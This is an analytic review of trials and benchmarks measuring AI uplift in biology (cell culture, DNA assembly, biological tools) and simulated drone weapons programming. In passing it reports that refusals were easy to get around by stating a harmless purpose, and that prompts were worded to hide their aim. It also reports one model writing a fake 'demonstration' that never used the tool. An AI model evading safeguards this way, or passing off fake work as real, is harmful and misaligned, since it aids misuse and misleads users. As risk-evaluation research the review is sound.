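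The models' usefulness also depended on the task. Participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To help with assembling DNA, the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular fragments and materials, and they often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

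The Los Alamos team first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, and some people found its interruptions distracting. The text-based o1 model seemed to avoid the red-button error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the models' high test scores and the small effect on people. Beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, in which case the same models might help experts much more. They may also have been unpractised at using AI, since they had only four hours of training. If so, the benefit to beginners should grow as people get used to the tools, even if the models stay the same.

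A member of the team, writing for METR, adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial conducted soon after a release may therefore underestimate what the model will eventually let people do. It may also overestimate this, because the participants received the laboratory, equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that anyone could set up a working laboratory alone.

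### Beginners at a computer

A trial with models from the same period produced a much larger effect on work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting to programming problems. Participants had 1.5 to 13 hours per task, depending on the set. Those in the AI group could chat with several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

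Average accuracy was about 5% for beginners without AI and just over 17% for those with it, which makes the success rate about 3.4 times as high. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which is the ratio of right to wrong answers with AI divided by the same ratio without it.

Zhang and colleagues used a less rigorous design than the laboratory trial. They recruited 57 people in two groups. The 47 with a technical background were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and each typically did one programming task. The other ten, who had studied subjects such as English or film, answered all the questions in the remaining six task sets over two months, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Comparing people with themselves keeps differences in ability from affecting the results. But most of the task sets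 depend on the same ten people, some participants had experience testing language models, and it is unclear how well they represent beginners in general.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four task sets for which the study gives both groups' scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, however, while the beginners had up to an hour and a half on these four sets. The extra time may explain part of the beginners' advantage, though the result is still remarkable for people with no training in biology.

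Models working alone often scored even higher than beginners with AI. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and beginners with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many participants therefore had a better answer available than the one they submitted. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of the people with AI tried to check its output, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

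Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest exception. Beginners with AI scored 27.8% on its questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1% and the average model 10.7%. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on such open-ended questions. However, some participants found questions from the test posted in full online, and some may have copied answers before the researchers stopped collecting data on it early for that reason. Participants also had hours to work and could use the web, while the models alone had to answer in one go.

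AI gave no advantage on the longest task set, a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours. People with AI scored 53.4% and people without it 58.2%, a difference well within chance. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the exercise depended on, and they suggest that this removed the hardest part, finding the paper. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from AI finding and explaining information, and it shrinks when someone already has the right document. The exercise also had problems, including an instruction missing from the participants' version.

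The programming tasks produced the most extreme results. On one, people with AI averaged 77.8% and people without it averaged 16.7%. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, which they describe as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The figure comes from AI models that searched participants' written comments for complaints, so it counts people who never mentioned safeguards as having had no trouble. The same method recorded an "LLM refusal" for 22% of the control group, who were not supposed to be using AI. The true share who got past the safeguards easily could be quite different.

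### Why the effect was smaller in the laboratory

Participants in both large trials used similar models, mostly through chat, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the AI.

On a computer task, the researchers give the participant a complete question in the vocabulary of the field, which a beginner can copy into a chat window without understanding it. In the laboratory, people received only a goal. They had to notice for themselves that something was wrong, decide what might be relevant and put it into words, because the chatbot could answer only what they asked.

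A mistake also does more damage in a laboratory than on a test, where it only loses a mark. When people in the computer trial said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. A beginner who acts on an equally confident wrong answer in a laboratory can ruin several days of work and may not learn which decision was at fault.

The primary outcome in the laboratory was also much more demanding because it required success at three different tasks, each with many steps. A modest improvement in the early steps may not show up in that outcome if most people still fail later. The cell-culture task and the step-by-step results suggest that something like this happened, but the data are too limited to establish it.

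### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biosecurity specialists believe that the need for tacit knowledge protects society from beginners with good instructions. Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, argue that this barrier is overrated. The main evidence against their view comes from the laboratory trials, especially the finding that only 5.2% of people completed the core tasks with help from models that had excellent scores on written tests.

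That contrast shows that something other than the models' knowledge held people back, but it's less clear that they lacked tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires tacit skills, such as sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, which students normally learn from a supervisor. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at it. At Los Alamos, three of five complete beginners without AI finished a three-day procedure, though with some help from staff.

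In the DNA assembly task, by contrast, the recorded problems included wrong sequences and wrong materials. Anyone who knows the right choices can write them down, so these failures are evidence of weaknesses in the chatbots of mid-2025, but they don't support the view that the knowledge can't be put into words. A model that always chose the right materials would remove that obstacle even if users' manual skills didn't improve.

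Evidence that beginners can learn laboratory work doesn't show how much AI helps them do it, so these results don't prove Brent and McKelvey right about AI. Participants in the internet arm may have learned cell culture from videos, and participants in both arms considered YouTube more helpful than any one model. If videos already teach much of the practical skill, then tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people assumed, and AI also has less to add.

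Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group that has no AI but follows a procedure that experts have written and tested, with all the right materials marked. If most of that group still failed, the obstacle would be in carrying out the work. If most succeeded, the other groups must have lacked correct information, which better models could supply. The published trials don't include such a group, so the laboratory results are good evidence that access to a mid-2025 chatbot was not enough for most beginners, but weaker evidence about the reason.

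The findings nevertheless surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat, according to the team member who wrote for METR. He also values the trial for measuring what beginners can do without AI, which experts had previously disagreed about. A future trial that found a gain of 15 percentage points would now be easier to interpret. Detecting that gain from a 6.6% baseline would take about 83 people per arm, slightly more than the first trial had.

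### Trained biologists

The published trials provide much less evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. OpenAI's 2024 study included fifty biologists with doctorates, but they wrote answers instead of doing experiments. No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts do laboratory work.

This gap matters because experts have many of the abilities that the beginners lacked, so the laboratory trial can't give an upper limit on how much AI would help them. But even without AI, experts would complete a standard procedure more often than beginners, which leaves less room for improvement. A trial with experts would have to use harder tasks or measure time and quality as well as success.

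METR's contributor explains why trials of experts doing new research are difficult. Experts are harder to recruit than beginners, especially in teams. Success is harder to define when the work is new, because there is no known answer to check results against. Research close to the frontier of a dangerous field also needs stricter oversight. He recommends piloting such trials now.

### No trial has a separate agent arm

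The AI in these biology trials could search for information and give advice, but the participants did the work. Two of the studies included "deep research" modes, a limited form of agentic use in which the AI searches many web pages and writes a report with little supervision. Neither study compared these modes with ordinary chat in a separate arm.

| Trial | What the AI arm had | Closest thing to agentic use |
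|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Chat with models from three developers | None reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat with several models | Deep Research, which participants used in 37.5% of tasks |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT with o1 | A deep research mode, which the team encouraged people to use |

Zhang and colleagues label two of their task sets "agentic". The word describes the tasks, such as writing a program to control laboratory equipment. The people in the AI condition still worked through chat.

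No published biology trial seems to have randomly assigned people to chat or to an agent on the same task. Hong and colleagues explicitly warn that their estimates may not hold once someone builds additional scaffolding and tools around the models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying the scaffold in uplift studies. Splitting their "people with AI" condition into chat and agentic use gives a design with four arms:

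| Arm | Who does the work | What a comparison would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | The person | The baseline |
| Chat | The person, with advice | Against internet only, the uplift from chat |
| Agent with a person | Both, with the agent able to run software and test its own work | Against chat, the extra uplift from agentic use |
| Agent alone | The agent | Against agent with a person, what the person adds or gets in the way of |

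All four arms would need the same task, materials and time limit, and the two arms in which people use AI should have the same underlying model. Otherwise a difference between chat and agent could reflect a better model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version of the AI for the whole trial. Neither large biology trial did so, because both teams wanted participants to have the newest models as they came out. The researchers would also have to fix the agent's scaffold.

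The existing results suggest that an agent would improve most on a chatbot in tasks such as designing a DNA assembly. Chat models gave wrong sequences and materials for that task, and the user had no easy way of knowing. An agent with suitable software could check a design before anyone ordered materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer errors of this kind. If many beginners in the computer trial held the models back, an agent could also make better use of the model's ability, because it needs fewer decisions from its user. There is much less reason to expect an agent to outperform a chatbot in helping people keep cells alive by hand.

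The fourth arm, in which the agent works alone, needs some adjustment for laboratory work because a software agent can't do the physical steps. One solution is to score the computer stage and the bench stage separately. The agent would produce a plan and a list of materials, and a trained technician who didn't know where the plan came from would follow it exactly. The same technician could also carry out the plans from the other arms, which would let researchers compare the quality of the plans without the effect of participants' manual skill. Researchers could then measure how far the participants got when they carried out the same plans themselves.

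Such a trial would need about 750 people across the three arms with people if 30% succeed with the internet, 42% with chat and 55% with an agent. Detecting either increase with 80% power takes between 230 and 250 people per arm. The first laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's contributor says that most of the cost is fixed and that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. A cheaper first step would be to test only the computer stage, where successes are more common, participants need days instead of weeks, and the difference between chat and an agent should be greatest.

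## How well agents carry out biological design work

No trials compare chatbots with agents, so most of the evidence about agents in biology comes from tests in which a model uses software tools to work on a design task without human help.

### What an agentic test adds to a question set

A question set might ask which program predicts a protein's shape, while an agentic test gives the model a protein, a computer and a goal. The model has to choose a program, get it running, supply data in the right format, interpret the output and submit a file, which a script checks against fixed criteria. A model may know which program to use but still fail because it loaded the wrong data, and a question set can't detect that failure.

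The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used both kinds of test. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates averaged 38%, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. AISI also asked models to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The models had to work out which DNA sequences they needed, fetch them from online databases, put them in order and write the result to a file. They could find and fetch the sequences even from a general description of the goal, but they struggled to complete the whole design and might, for instance, join the sequences in the wrong order.

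In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* repeated the plasmid finding, but the models it described were by then at least a year old. Even those models could be useful to a specialist, who can put the sequences in order herself once an agent has collected them. AISI suggests that AI might shorten plasmid design from weeks to days.

### Experts and agents on the same tasks

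The most detailed comparison with human experts comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models and a group of biologists the same three tasks. The first was to divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. The second was to get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to spot dangerous sequences. The third was to program a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The agents could write and run code, and had the manufacturer's simulator for the robot task. Software marked the results and gave partial credit for each criterion met.

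The biologists had doctorates or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology, and at least two years of programming. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Each model attempted each task ten times.

| Task | Experts' average | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Getting past order checks | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
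| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model they could score beat the median expert on every task, but the median expert seems to have done poorly on at least two of the tasks. Their averages, standard errors and rankings for the first task are consistent with seven of the twelve experts scoring zero, four scoring 0.75 and one getting full marks, which would make the median zero. On the order-checking task, the figures imply that the lower seven of the thirteen experts averaged less than 0.05. The models therefore did about as well as the experts who produced a usable answer, and they failed completely much less often.

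The experts scored low partly because of the test's format. Liu and colleagues note that a biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated website or by hand, but the test required a program, and several experts made coding errors. The researchers recommend letting experts use their usual tools in future. A beginner could use the same website, so the low expert scores are a poor baseline for measuring how much an agent would help a beginner.

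Models did best on the two tasks with well-documented methods and worst on getting past the order checks, for which no published method exists. Only four of the eight models have a score on that task. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, even though the researchers worded the instructions to hide their purpose. The averages leave out refusals, so they measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score on designing DNA pieces while refusing at least half of the samples.

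Model scores on *ABC-Bench* have risen quickly. In a 2025 version, the best model, Grok 3, averaged 53% across the tasks, and the experts averaged 24%. In the 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% and the experts averaged 25%. The two versions may differ in detail, but the nearly constant expert score suggests that the tasks did not become much easier. The benchmark has little room left to measure progress, because two of its three tasks already have perfect scores.

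Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using harmless DNA from a commercial kit. A person photographed the robot's deck, told OpenAI's o4-mini-high where the materials were, and ran the programs it wrote. When a program produced an error, the person gave the message to the model, which usually fixed the fault in one try. Sequencing confirmed that the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments, a result compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

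This was better than the same model's result in simulation. Liu and colleagues think the model did better in the laboratory because a person ran every program and reported the errors, whereas in the simulator the model did not always test its own work. Because a person relayed the errors, the experiment was closer to chat use than to agentic use. The difference in results suggests that the model's weakness was in checking its work, which a better scaffold could force it to do. Chan and colleagues also note that a scaffold can raise a system's capability above that of the bare model.

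SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* concludes that AI is making certain technical steps accessible to more people but does not yet automate the whole process.

### Choosing software and running it

Much biological design now depends on specialised software called biological tools. Some predict how a protein will behave, and others design new proteins. Many have no simple interface, so a newcomer can get stuck on installation or data formats before doing any biology. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could remove that obstacle. They tested seven models, four closed and three open-weight (free for anyone to download and run), and scored how well the models chose a tool separately from how well they operated it.

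The agents answered 61 questions about which tool to use, and they could search the web. In 32 of the questions, they had to identify a tool with a particular function, such as generating protein structures. In the other 29, they had to identify a tool suited to a design goal with some potential for harm. They answered each question once with a list of 53 options and once without. On the function questions, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the options (guessing would score about 2%), and most did nearly as well without them. On the design-goal questions, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%.

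Refusals and content filters caused part of that drop, especially among the closed models. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the second set may have been harder, and the drop doesn't prove that models have trouble applying what they know to a concrete goal. The refusals were easy to get around. In some cases a model declined to help but offered to answer if the user described a harmless purpose.

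To test whether agents could operate biological design tools, the researchers gave them the code of two tools and asked for a small demonstration of each. One tool predicts how mutations help a viral protein escape the immune system. Agents had to reproduce results from the tool's published paper after the researchers had removed the relevant tables. The other tool designs proteins. Agents had to use it to produce a variant of a known protein that shared less than 90% of the original's sequence. One version of this task used a harmless fluorescent protein, and the other used a viral protein. Each agent made ten attempts at each version of a task.

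Agents that accepted the tasks could usually complete them, but few did so every time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which Lee and colleagues expected to be among the strongest, refused most of the work on viral proteins or had it blocked by filters. The open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones on the fluorescent protein, though the researchers caution that this task was too easy to reveal a gap in design ability. Still, the result shows that someone who is refused help by a closed model could get similar help with these basic steps from a model without such controls.

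Lee and colleagues also describe earlier OpenAI tests in which a version of GPT-4o succeeded 10% of the time at a task using a protein-structure tool, while other models, including o1, never succeeded. The task differs from those in ABC-Bench, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they are consistent with the rise in ABC-Bench scores.

In most of the failures, the agent made a single mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked gaps in a data file and produced a protein of the wrong length. GPT-5.5 submitted sequences that began incorrectly, although its own output showed the problem. Grok 4.3 often decided that the computer was too weak to run the design tool, despite instructions to the contrary, and wrote a "demonstration" that never used the tool, which a careless user might mistake for a real design. Lee and colleagues think that a careful user could prevent many of these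 failures by asking follow-up questions, even without knowing the tool.

The researchers also varied how much biological guidance the instructions contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More guidance did not reliably help. Stating the correct length of the fluorescent protein removed a common error, but on the viral protein, agents did worse as the instructions grew more detailed. The extra details may have led them to focus on one data source and neglect another that they also needed. If so, an expert's advantage over a beginner in using an agent may come less from knowing more biology than from noticing when the agent has gone wrong.

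Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the designs would work. They asked for one candidate, checked basic properties such as its length, and did no laboratory work. A real project would generate many candidates, filter them by computer and test the best ones in a laboratory. Some of the proteins had predicted shapes close to the original's, but this does not show that they would function.

### Rebuilding a tool that is not public

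Some developers withhold a biological tool's code or training details, either to protect its commercial value or to prevent misuse. If an agent can rebuild the tool from a published description, withholding the code gives less protection. In October 2026, AISI worked with SecureBio to test whether agents can do this. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave coding agents training data, a limited description of a tool, and a fixed amount of time and computing power. The agents had no internet access and had to design, write and train their own version, which the researchers scored on data the agents had not seen.

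The set included two openly available protein-design tools and a closed molecular-design tool. Agents reproduced some of the tools to a substantial degree but had limited success with a highly complex one. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also found moderate evidence that agents were partly remembering published code instead of working from the description. That would make the results for the open tools overstate how well agents could rebuild a tool whose code had never been public. The closed tool is a better test of that ability because its code is much less likely to have been in the training data.

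Rebuilding a biological AI tool from a paper takes more than running existing software, because the agent has to make design decisions and train a model. But the task is still programming with a numerical score at the end, and one would expect agents to do best at that kind of work. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says the institute expects agents to improve at this as their coding and scientific reasoning get better, which would weaken safeguards that depend on keeping a tool's code private.

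### A loop that includes real experiments

Almost all tests so far have been run on computers. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an exception, a design cycle in which the test step was a physical experiment. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to improve a routine cloning procedure, in which a laboratory inserts a gene into a plasmid and gets bacteria to copy it. They used a harmless gene for a fluorescent protein and aimed to get as many correct copies as possible from a fixed amount of DNA.

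In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the step that joins the DNA. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and uploaded the results, and the best results went into the instructions for the next round. People answered the model's clarifying questions but did not otherwise guide it. They had chosen the problem, the starting procedure and the measure of success, and they did all the laboratory work in this loop. They also postponed any proposal that needed materials the laboratory did not have.

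Most of OpenAI's 79-fold improvement came from a single batch of suggestions, which a chatbot could also have provided. GPT-5 proposed 13 changes to the step that gets the DNA into the bacteria, and the scientists kept the best one, which made that step 36 times as efficient. The five-round loop made the joining step 2.6 times as efficient. The two improvements together gave the 79-fold gain.

Feedback may explain little of even the 2.6-fold gain. When scientists repeated the best variation from the first round for a later comparison, it gave a 2.4-fold improvement. The two figures come from different experiments and may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that the four later rounds added little. The best confirmed variation came from the fifth round, which is some evidence that the model learned from the results. Having more attempts could also explain this, since the best of 44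 proposals will tend to beat the best of ten even if the model learns nothing. Asking GPT-5 for all 44 proposals at once, without showing it any results, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The scientists tested each proposal only once in the initial rounds, so some scored well by luck. When they retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects. They then repeated the tests of the final candidates three times, which makes the reported gains more reliable than the early scores. They also removed the new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and the procedure worked less well, which supports GPT-5's explanation of why it worked.

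OpenAI says that, as far as it knows, the combination of ingredients was new to this kind of method. It doesn't expect the new joining step to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. The study didn't compare GPT-5 with human experts working on the same problem with the same number of experiments, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was faster or better than a good biologist.

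The problem suited an AI unusually well because each cycle took one or two days, the laboratory could test several proposals at once, and a colony count gave a clear result.

A robot also ran two versions of the procedure from start to finish. It produced about a tenth as many colonies as humans had, but it measured a 2.1-fold improvement where they had measured 2.4-fold, so it could rank procedures about as well as people could.

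### From a test score to a person's project

None of these tests compared people with and without the agent, so none measured uplift. A user could improve on the agent's result in RAND's test by catching a wrong sequence length, or do worse than the agent by overruling correct answers, as beginners often did in the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues.

AISI does report one result for people, though they only had to write plans, not carry them out. Non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with a group that had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, the gain in success depends on the baseline. If 10% of people succeeded with the internet alone, about 34% would succeed with AI, and if 50% succeeded with the internet alone, about 82% would with AI. AISI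 had a selection of the plans tested in a laboratory to check that its marking scheme tracked what works, which makes the measure stronger than expert opinion alone.

Chan and colleagues cite a case that bears more directly on agents, in which junior researchers successfully edited genes with help from CRISPR-GPT, a system of cooperating agents that plans the experiment, designs the necessary molecules and writes the instructions. The result shows that people can turn an agent's design into a working experiment, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the researchers would have succeeded without the system.

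Partial credit makes it hard to convert a benchmark score into a chance of success. A score of 0.75 on designing DNA pieces could mean that three designs in four were perfect, or that every design met three-quarters of the criteria and none would have worked. Multiplying the scores for several steps, as the p^k model does with probabilities, would therefore give a meaningless number. Liu and colleagues want future tests to cover more steps of the path to harm so that developers can estimate the chance of completing all of it. The results would need to show how often an agent's output was good enough for the next step to proceed.

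The tests also favour work that a script can check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to repair or rewrite scientific programs. One rewritten program matched the original on more than 99.8% of the DNA readings in a test, and another cut a 15-hour job to 15 minutes. But the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct. People can check a rewritten program by comparing its output with the original's, but they have to test a new biological design by experiment because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

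*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, including experimental planning, automated laboratory work and repeated optimisation. The components exist separately, but RAND's agents used one tool at a time, and the three ABC-Bench tasks did not feed into each other. Plasmid design shows why the connections matter, since the models AISI tested could fetch the parts and still fail to put them together.

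All the physical experiments described here used harmless materials. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with a laboratory confirming the result. The lack of such a study is only weak evidence that AI could not do it, because no responsible laboratory would attempt the experiment. Harmless projects can still narrow the uncertainty, especially if researchers test a complete design cycle.

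## How well agents write weapons software in simulation

A drone's flight software is easier to test than most biological designs because a simulator can replace the aircraft, the wind and the target. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of a complete design cycle, in which five models wrote and repeatedly revised programs for a simulated drone. The tasks included steering the drone into a vehicle, dropping a weight on a target, and flying a route with unreliable GPS.

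### A fixed budget of launches

Each model worked alone, without the internet. It had a written brief, a place to write and run code, and a small simulated quadcopter in an environment with wind, imperfect sensors and a camera. After each launch it received the data an engineer would collect from a test flight: the outcome, the flight path, the sensor log and images from the onboard camera. It then revised its program and launched again, until it had made 15 launches in the dropping task or 12 in each of the other two. Anthropic repeated the whole trial 5 to 10 times at each difficulty setting.

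Conditions varied a little from launch to launch, so a model could not succeed by memorising one scenario. All the models faced the same variations, which makes their scores comparable. The simulator measured results such as the final distance from the target, so nobody had to judge code quality.

Because the agent has only 12 launches, the task tests whether it can work out from each failure what to change, as well as whether it can program. With unlimited launches, a weak agent could keep changing numbers until something worked.

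The scores also depend on which launches count. In the guidance task, Anthropic counted hits across all 12 launches. An agent that missed six times and then hit six times would score 50%, the same as an agent whose program hit half the time throughout, even though the first agent ended up with a much better program. In the navigation task, agents used the 12 flights only for development. Anthropic then scored the finished program on five new flights, which gives a clearer measure of its quality.

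### Scores by task and difficulty

Anthropic tested guidance in nine settings, which differed in how the vehicle moved, what it looked like and what surrounded it. Each model made 540 launches, in five trials of 12 per setting. In the dropping task, the drone carried three weights per flight, and a flight succeeded if the median miss was within five metres. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the other four models are Anthropic's own.

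| Task and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, parked and highly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Guidance, vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Guidance, low-contrast vehicle | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guidance, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Dropping, still target | Nearly 100% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
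| Dropping, slow-moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under 50% |
| Dropping, camouflaged and zig-zagging car | 44% | 53% | 30% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Dropping, weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

No model consistently solved the guidance settings in which the vehicle was camouflaged, tried to evade the drone or stood among decoys.

The average over nine settings depends heavily on which settings Anthropic chose. Opus 5's 20% hit rate represents about 108 hits, 48 of them in the easiest setting. Without that setting, its hit rate would have been about one in eight. Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits came in the easiest setting.

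Launches within a trial are not independent, because the model keeps its program from one launch to the next. The 80% for Opus 5 and the 70% for Mythos Preview each come from only five separate attempts at writing the program, so chance could easily explain the gap. The lead of 20% to 13% across all nine settings is more convincing because it is based on 45 attempts per model.

In the dropping task, the median miss alone can make a program look far more reliable than it is. In gusty wind, Opus 5's program had a median miss of 3.9 metres, which would count as a success, but only 28% of its flights succeeded. The median covers only the weights that the program released, so on many flights it probably released none.

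In the navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 usually stopped within a metre or two of the destination when the GPS signal was clean. When the signal dropped out on the final approach, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away, with about a third of its flights ending within five metres. The two Mythos models ended just under 30 metres away, and Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 more than 100. All the models did poorly when a false signal drifted slowly away from the true position, and none succeeded in the hardest setting, a long route with several kinds of interference.

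### What the best model did between launches

In the guidance task, Opus 5 changed about 9% of its lines of code per launch, while Mythos Preview changed 25% and made roughly five times as many major restructurings. Small changes make it easier to learn from a launch. If an agent changes one thing and the drone gets closer to the target, the change probably helped, although the varying conditions leave some doubt. If it rewrites a quarter of the program, a harmful change may cancel out the effect of a useful one, so the agent can't tell that the useful one helped.

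Agents may also refine their programs because those programs were better to begin with. A program that almost works needs only small corrections, while one that fails badly gives an agent good reason to start over. Opus 5 also turned to more advanced methods earlier, so it may have had better programs to refine. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every model the same half-working program and comparing how much each one improves it.

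Opus 5 wrote its own small physics model of the drone and tested its program there before using a launch, which no other AI model did. Anthropic thinks this may be the most important difference between them. These tests did not count against the launch budget, so Opus 5 could save its launches for finding faults that the physics model could not reveal.

*Project Pilot*, a study by Anthropic and Andon Labs of whether models can program a drone to find and follow a person, describes the same habit in Claude Fable 5. Before using up a submission, Fable 5 built a simplified copy of what it thought the test environment looked like and caught some easy bugs there. In *DroneBench*, the aerospace engineer Holder gave models 15 to 30 attempts at each of four drone-control problems and found a related change between two generations of Claude. On one problem, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly tried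 values one at a time at random, whereas the next generation formed a hypothesis about the system and searched systematically.

More launches would probably have raised the scores, but by less and less. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) is a benchmark of 47 civilian engineering tasks in which agents revise a design over a fixed number of attempts. It found that the chance of improving the design on the nth attempt falls roughly as 1/n, and that later improvements tend to be smaller. If the 1/n pattern held exactly, the number of improvements after n attempts would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Compared with 12 attempts, 24 would then yield only 22% more improvements, and 120 would yield 73% more. Guidance software may not follow this curve, because fixing a single fault can turn a string of misses into hits.

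### The gap to open-weight models

Kimi K3's scores matter because it is an open-weight model, so no developer can watch or block what people do with it. How far it trails Opus 5 depends on the task, so a single figure for the gap between open and closed models would be misleading. When dropping weights on a still target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights. When the target moved slowly, it succeeded on 53%, compared with 76% for Opus 5. In guidance against a vehicle at road speed, it scored 1.6% (one hit in 60 launches), compared with 47% for Opus 5.

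Anthropic argues that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety" because open models will eventually close it. They have nearly closed it on the simplest tasks. On harder tasks, a determined user could run Kimi K3 hundreds of times in a simulator and keep the best program, though repeated failures with the same cause would limit the gain.

The models at both ends of the comparison are already out of date. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) included Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model in the series, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's test also did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes as far better than earlier general models at controlling robots.

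### Outside tests and missing baselines

Anthropic chose the tasks, ran them on mostly its own models and scored the results. It also cites the results to support its new classifiers and the case for protecting democracies' lead in advanced chips. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes outside confirmation more valuable, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Vals AI cites the drone results but studied a different question, whether models are willing to pick out targets in drone and satellite images. The models were usually willing, but Vals AI did not establish how effective they would be in a real weapons system.

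The closest outside test is Drone-Bench, which Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, developed in consultation with Anthropic for *Project Pilot*. Andon Labs ran the evaluations itself and gave Anthropic no access to the benchmark. Drone-Bench divides the job of finding and following a person in an office into five parts: making a 3D model of the office, locating the drone, planning a route, recognising the person and following them. Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers on simulated versions of each part.

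Drone-Bench has a baseline, which Anthropic's weapons tests lack. Andon Labs' staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, wrote their own solution to each part with the help of coding agents, and a model passes a part if it does at least as well. Fable 5, the best of the 15 models, passed four of the five parts in at least one of ten runs, but its average run passed only three. Anthropic and Andon Labs estimate that models' best performance is about six months ahead of what they do consistently. In September, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the benchmark.

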